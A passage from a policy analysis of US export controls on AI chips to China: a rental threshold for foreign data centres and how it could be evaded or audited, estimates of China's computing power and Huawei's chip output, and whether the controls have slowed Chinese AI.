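An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can hold 757 of them, with a total TPP of 11.98 million, without exceeding the threshold. For the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is 333 chips. Nvidia sells many of its Blackwell chips in racks of 72, where each chip has a TPP of up to about 40,000. At either TPP, four full racks are below the threshold, and a fifth would take the total over it.

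TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much computing power the customers can use at once but not how long they can use it. At the rate used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, 757 H100s would finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 38 days, one of 10²⁵ in just over a year, and one of 10²⁶ in more than ten years. The threshold is less than half of what a small buyer in most countries could have ordered each year under the Diffusion Rule.

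The rentals reported before the rule were far above it:

| Customer and place | Blackwell chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Separate data centres needed to stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | About 2,300 | 83 million | 7 | 7 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 | 46 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | About 36,000 | 1.3 billion | 108 | 109 |

The last column assumes 333 chips in each data centre. Splitting an order like this is the obvious way around the rule, so BIS adds "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A cloud company with seven connected sites in Indonesia therefore could not rent INF Tech 333 chips at each, though seven unrelated companies might each be able to without knowing about the others.

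INF Tech could then connect the sites itself. Suppose it trains the same model as in the example of RAND's fixed sets, and the seven sites average their results once every 500 steps over a 1 GB/s connection. The sites would calculate for about 39 minutes, then spend a little over three minutes communicating, which is about 8 per cent of the time. BIS could argue that the customer's software had linked the data centres, but it would have to show that the sellers knew.

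Splitting is much less practical for ByteDance, which would need 109 separate sites for its Malaysian plan. The rule is therefore most likely to stop very large clusters, which matter most for training frontier models.

Like a fixed set, the rule limits the use of finished models less than it limits training. Copies of a model can answer different customers' questions without exchanging data, so a service runs about as well across seven sites as at one. Even a single site with 757 H100s could hold dozens of copies of a model with a trillion weights.

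The threshold would also be less strict if BIS counted each Chinese customer separately. In its explanation of the rule, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese companies use the same data centre, counting them separately would allow 7,570 H100s in total, ten times as many as counting them together. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the way BIS adds up computing power key issues for public comment.

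### Responses to the rule

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to close loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

The effect on cloud companies was probably large. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled in about the first two weeks. That is about five times the value of ByteDance's Malaysian deal. The total includes projects that may go ahead once BIS grants a licence, so the lasting loss could be much smaller. Nanos and colleagues, who wrote the SemiAnalysis article, also said that suppliers and investors were holding back from anything related to China.

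Morrison Foerster advised companies with several sites to consider separating the chips they rent to Chinese customers from the rest. This would make compliance easier to prove. It would also help a company keep each site below the threshold, if BIS accepts that the sites are no longer linked.

The rule puts the five countries' own companies at a disadvantage. A Malaysian cloud company must now wait for a licence to buy chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without one. BIS also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, stricter licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. It could put the people and companies involved on the Entity List. Governments that want to avoid these penalties will have to police data centres on Washington's behalf, and some may try to reduce their dependence on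 American chips instead.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more models at home and run them abroad. The threshold encourages this division. Training more models at home would increase demand in China for licensed H200s, Huawei's processors and smuggled chips. SemiAnalysis still expects the largest Chinese cloud companies to double their leasing of foreign data centres between 2026 and 2029, which suggests it doesn't expect the rule to end the trade.

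### Renting on American soil

A Chinese company can still rent any number of chips in the United States. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, estimates that American data centres provide about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips (reported in Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). The group thinks ByteDance accounts for most of that share, and expects the company to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips in American data centres by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

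If ByteDance accounted for the whole 13 per cent, China's remote access worldwide would be equivalent to about 460,000 Blackwells. The ends of the range give totals of 77,000 and 1.5 million, so this estimate is little more than a guess. SemiAnalysis, also cited by Rogelberg, expects Chinese spending on American data-centre computing to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with 60,000 chips, which would cost $4.8 billion at the $80,000 per chip that Tencent agreed to pay in Japan. SemiAnalysis may be including buildings or contracts that run for many years.

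Whatever its size, the American share shows that BIS has only partly changed its view of renting. Section 744.24 applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip abroad. It doesn't apply when someone moves a chip from a warehouse in California to a data centre in Ohio, even if ByteDance is the only customer. On 3 December Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. He called remote access "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole.

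One argument for leaving this route open is that the American government can watch a data centre in Ohio much more closely than one in Johor, and could order the provider to cut off a customer. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies prefer third countries for this reason. Some of the American rentals may also be for TikTok's American business, of which ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent, rather than for Chinese AI laboratories. But if BIS is right that 758 H100s in Japan could help a Chinese company train a dangerous model, the same chips in Ohio could too.

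The main bill on the subject is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate how foreigners use controlled items through the internet or a cloud service, even if no chip changes hands or is put to a new use abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology reads the bill as covering foreign use of chips hosted in the United States.

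The bill would let BIS restrict rentals but would not require it to stop any particular one, so Chinese companies could go on renting chips in Ohio until BIS wrote another rule. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, tells cloud companies to expect closer checks on customers and records of individual transactions. The Senate version, S. 3519, was not among the three chip bills that Techkoll reported in the defence bill in December. Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, thought this bill or something similar would probably advance, but warned that badly designed restrictions would damage American interests.

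### Finding out who the customers are

All of these rules depend on knowing who is renting. A customer in Shanghai can set up a company in Singapore, pay from a local bank account and connect through a server in Tokyo. It can also go through a reseller that rented 5,000 chips from the data centre and divided them among its own customers. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control. Sellers of servers already make the same check, and it has the same weaknesses when applied to rentals.

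BIS has a model for stricter checks in its January 2026 rule on H200 sales. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* notes that applicants must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and several other countries. BIS could require similar lists for licences under section 744.24 and compare the names with its own intelligence, although a front company in Singapore would not appear on a list of users located in China.

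An auditor could check the lists against provisioning records, which a cloud company creates whenever it assigns machines to a customer's account. These records show how many chips of each type an account had, and when. In the survey of verification methods described earlier, Ansari rated billing records, which are closely related, as usable now.

Suppose a data centre in Japan has 10,000 H100s. Its records show that one account has 500 and another has 400, and ownership documents show that both accounts belong to a group in Shanghai. Each account is below the threshold, but their combined 14.2 million TPP exceeds it. The auditor can then add up the chips assigned to every account, along with those idle or under repair, and compare the total with the 10,000 installed. If the total is 800 short, someone may be using those chips without recording it.

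The auditor needs the full log because a check on one random day could easily miss a violation. If the Shanghai group exceeds the threshold on only five days in a 30-day month, such a check has a one-in-six chance of catching it. When an account belongs to a reseller, the auditor also needs the records of the reseller and of any company further down the chain. A seller could require access to these records in its contracts, but smaller resellers might switch to another seller rather than agree.

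The rule's exemption for recommendation systems depends on what the chips are used for, but provisioning records show only who has them. ByteDance could rent 10,000 H100s in Japan to choose videos for its users and use the same chips at night to train a language model, and the records would look the same as if it had only chosen videos. To tell the difference, an auditor would have to examine the programs or rely on one of the proofs of use that researchers are still developing.

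## What the controls have done to China's computing power

In early 2026 Chinese companies had access to AI computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, more than a third of it rented outside China. American companies had several times as much, and the gap has grown since. Yet the best Chinese AI models are only months behind the best American ones. The controls therefore look much more successful when judged by computing power than by model quality.

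### China's chips by source

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips from each source in H100-equivalents, measuring each chip by its peak 8-bit speed relative to an H100's. The count leaves out the H200s that BIS licensed during 2026.

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.4 |
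| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 7.0 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 2.0 |
| Chips rented outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 3.0 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 2.7 |

The figures for lawful purchases are the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Company reports also give a fair idea of how many chips Chinese designers have sold, but whether those chips reach their advertised speeds is less certain. The figures for smuggled and rented chips come from simulations that combine many guesses. News of the Super Micro case alone raised the estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 chips smuggled by the end of 2025, which would bring China's total to about three million. The largest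 unknown among the rentals is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses.

Nick Corvino's companion article in ChinaTalk also estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, working backwards from the computing power that China's AI models need. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Corvino had to assume what share of China's chips is working at any moment. He chose 20 per cent from a plausible range of 10 to 30 per cent. At 10 per cent, the same demand would require 5.6 million H100-equivalents, and at 30 per cent, 1.9 million.

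The table understates China's capacity to run models because it compares chips by arithmetic speed. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents by that measure. By memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text, they equal about 1.8 million H100s.

ChinaTalk's total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading designers had sold worldwide. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies' share was just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025 and had been falling. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI counts only Huawei chips and lawfully bought Nvidia and AMD chips, which together make up about 6 per cent of the world total in ChinaTalk's figures.

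The Chinese government put the computing power of chips inside the country at 2,185 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second) in June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026), a Russian news report. That equals about 2.2 million H100s if these are 16-bit operations, but only 1.1 million if they are 8-bit. ChinaTalk's estimate earlier in the year was 1.8 million.

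### Horinger and Colossus 2

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips. That is about 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

Satellites cannot see chips, but they can see the equipment that cools them. Cottier and Bye worked as follows:

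1. They identified the type, size and number of cooling units on each building, and calculated how much heat the units could remove. Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, so this gives a limit on the power of the servers inside.
2. They excluded the northern part of the site, where the buildings have too few cooling towers for AI servers. The four remaining buildings could support 286 megawatts.
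3. They looked for signs of operation, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured blurs where fans were turning. Three buildings were running.
4. They used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips were inside, allowing four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also adjusts its power estimate for empty racks. Operators in the area reportedly fill about 76 per cent of their racks, which reduces the estimate to 216 megawatts for all four buildings and 170 megawatts for the three in operation.

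The 90 per cent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched widely for bigger Chinese sites and found only two, at Ulanqab and Wuhu, likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They could have missed a secret site or a larger one with unusual cooling.

According to Epoch AI's record of the world's largest AI data centres, the largest in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger reached that size two years later. At the rate used in earlier sections, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each H100, Horinger would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take almost a year, compared with less than a month on Colossus 2.

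Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, while a real H100 needs about 1.4 including its share of the cooling. China can supply the extra electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. China's capacity is thus more than 40 per cent of America's, but the country has a much smaller share of the chips, which suggests that chips are the tighter limit.

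### Huawei's output and its memory

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips by computing power. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. In the full report, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips, equal to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. If Chinese companies used all the Huawei chips, ChinaTalk's total would rise to about 3.7 million, but China's share of the world total would still fall unless those companies also rented or smuggled many more Nvidia chips.

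Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. This gives it a TPP of about 8,000, half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, it is also about a third slower than the Ascend 910C, which it replaces, though it supports an 8-bit number format that the 910C lacks. Huawei shrank the two compute dies from about 665 mm² each to about 400 mm². Many of the older dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas Huawei now relies mainly on the Chinese foundry SMIC. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so the smaller ones let SMIC produce more working chips.

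The 950 comes in two versions because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce. The 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory and is meant for reading a user's input, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The 950DT has faster memory for generating the answer. Epoch AI's breakdown of the 2026 output shows how few chips depend on Chinese HBM:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
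| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US controls on it took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share during 2026. The size of the smuggled supply is much less certain, because Epoch AI inferred it from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

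With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028, though the reasons would change. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much arithmetic, so its output is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in HBM to fall to 11 times as Chinese memory makers expand, and its lead in arithmetic per gigabyte to rise to 9 times as its chips improve, which would leave its output about 100 times Huawei's. Even in an optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

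Demand in China already exceeds what Huawei can make. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that the company had put off selling its AI chips abroad. In the dispute over the H200, this supports the view that imported chips mostly add to China's computing power. If the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS approved for China were all H200s and all arrived, they would add as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026.

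### What Chinese laboratories do with Huawei chips

On 1 December 2026 the Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950. The company said these chips were already handling a large amount of customer traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that requests in a two-hour sample averaged about 98,000 input tokens. Half received the first token of an answer within 277 milliseconds, and the model then produced about 138 tokens a second for each user.

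The quick start is largely due to caching, in which the system stores its work on text it has already read. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the share of input that came from the cache at 97.2 per cent. The chips processed only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request, and without the cache they would have had to process about 36 times as many. The figures are still good evidence that the Ascend 950 can run a commercial service, but a service that receives mostly new text would perform worse.

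Training has proved harder. When DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers and still could not complete a run, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's earlier article *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicted that Chinese developers would keep choosing Western chips for training when they could get them.

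More recently, the food-delivery company Meituan said it had trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. The arithmetic is plausible. If each chip had half the speed of an H100 and Meituan used it as efficiently, the cluster could complete 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days. China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half* concludes that a company no longer needs imported chips for exactly the kind of training the controls were meant to prevent. That would be an important change, but 50,000 such chips are equivalent to only 25,000 H100s, and Colossus 2 has more than a million.

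### Why the gap between models is smaller

Parekh (2026), in the November newsletter article *AI*, says that American models led Chinese ones by three to six months until recently and that the lead is now widening to about nine months. The size of the lead depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests from July 2026 in which the British and American governments' AI testing bodies assessed Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking tasks. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best closed models gained full control of the target program about 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not have seen the same difference.

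Better algorithms are one reason a country can have far fewer chips and still be only months behind. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, and many of these methods spread through publications and open models. A laboratory with less computing power can reach the leader's present level once methods have improved enough:

delay in years = ln(computing disadvantage) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

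Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The range is so wide that the same delay can correspond to very different disadvantages:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Delay with a tenth of the computing power | Disadvantage that would cause a nine-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 2.3 times |
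| 10 times | 12 months | 5.6 times |
| 60 times | 7 months | 22 times |

The formula assumes that the follower learns each new method at once and has no other help. Chinese laboratories may take longer to learn methods that American companies keep secret, but they do have other help.

One form of help is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is cheaper than discovering good answers by trial and error. But it requires access to the stronger model, which American companies can restrict, and it works better for catching up than for taking the lead. Parekh lists distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips as the three American sources that kept Chinese laboratories close, and writes that Washington and the American laboratories acted against all three in November.

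Renting chips abroad has probably made the biggest difference to the hardware available for training. ByteDance and Alibaba have trained language models on rented chips in South-East Asia, although ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use such chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data from China. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), the South China Morning Post forecast that rented computing power would grow from about one million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast predates the November rule on foreign data centres, so it could be much too high.

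The gap between individual laboratories is also smaller than the gap between national totals. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and several laboratories share the rest. A Chinese laboratory can narrow the gap for one important training run by using most of its chips on that run, which leaves fewer for its other work.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

The controls have almost certainly reduced China's supply of advanced chips. Without them, Chinese companies could have bought H100s and their successors from Nvidia, and Huawei could have kept using TSMC's factories and Korean memory. If Chinese buyers had taken only a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would have received 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as Huawei will make. Because HBM is scarce worldwide, many of those chips would have been diverted from American buyers, so the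 controls have helped the United States as well as limiting China.

The controls explain only part of the shortage. Even without them, Chinese companies might not have had the money to buy as many chips as American companies, and in 2026 Beijing held back H200s that BIS had approved. The early controls were also weak, since Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H800 to China until late 2023.

The effect on models is much harder to estimate, since nobody can observe a China that faced no controls. Without them, Chinese laboratories might have overtaken American ones, or they might have stayed a few months behind while serving far more customers. The American lead has widened recently, which is consistent with a growing shortage of chips, but a few good models from either country could change that lead. It is plausible that the controls delayed Chinese models by months, but there is little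 evidence of a delay of several years, given how close Chinese models have remained to American ones.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the shortage will get worse as demand grows, and that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures support this. But the article says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That claim must rest on a much lower estimate of Huawei's current output, because a hundred times its 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times Nvidia's.

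### Whether they strengthened China's chip industry

Critics say the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia's share in China has fallen below 60 per cent, and Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Udinmwen's *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (2026) describes a $295 billion plan for a national data-centre network that would use mostly Chinese chips. More customers also help Huawei improve its software, because they find faults that Huawei's engineers can fix.

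Some of China's shift to domestic chips would have happened without the AI chip controls. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that China's effort to make its own chips began years before the AI boom. The United States also cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, which gave Huawei a strong reason to become independent. But without the controls, most Chinese developers would probably have kept buying Nvidia's faster chips, leaving Huawei with fewer customers and less feedback.

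The controls on memory and chipmaking equipment have the opposite effect, because they limit what Huawei can supply to those customers. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Without the controls, Huawei would have faced more competition but could have offered much better chips. In 2025 a Huawei executive said Chinese firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. That claim is hard to reconcile with Huawei's 2026 product line, in which half the chips use slower memory and at least another quarter depend on old or smuggled foreign stock.

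The controls have therefore probably raised the sales of China's chip industry and the investment in it, while lowering the quality of its products. It is uncertain which effect will matter more in ten years. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits in its AI chips from 2030, which could partly make up for its older manufacturing process. Much of the equipment for joining two layers is outside the export controls. If the technique works at scale, the controls may have helped create a competitor that needs little from the United States. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to start stacking denser layers two years before Huawei.

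### Whether cheaper training makes thresholds obsolete

A fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The November rule lets a foreign data centre rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies. In 90 days, those chips can perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1/42 of a 10²⁶-operation training run. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the same chips will be able to train a model that matches today's 10²⁶-operation model in about three years and five months. If efficiency increases 60-fold each year, that will take 11 months.

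Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of halting dangerous AI development, concludes that they would have to continually lower any such threshold. If a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a dangerous model, controlling computing power would probably become impossible. This is a serious objection to using chip controls to permanently deny China a particular ability, such as designing a weapon. The controls can delay that ability, which may be useful if defenders have time to prepare.

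Algorithms would have improved even without the controls. Hugging Face links the rise of efficient Chinese models to changes in the supply of chips, and a shortage gives engineers a reason to save computation. But American companies also gain from every method that Chinese laboratories publish. No one can say how many of those methods researchers would have found without the controls, and even estimates of the overall rate of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of 20.

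The objection is much weaker against controls meant to preserve an American lead. A method that lets China train today's best model with a tenth of the computation also lets an American company train a better one on the chips it already has. More chips also let a company serve more customers, and some models give better answers when they can run for longer. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues, and the chips used to serve them cannot train a new model at the same time.

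Computing power also helps researchers find better algorithms. If each experiment needs 1,000 H100s for a week, a laboratory with all of Horinger could run 81 experiments at once, while one with all of Colossus 2 could run more than 1,100. Most would fail, but the second laboratory would learn in one week what would take the first about fourteen weeks to learn.
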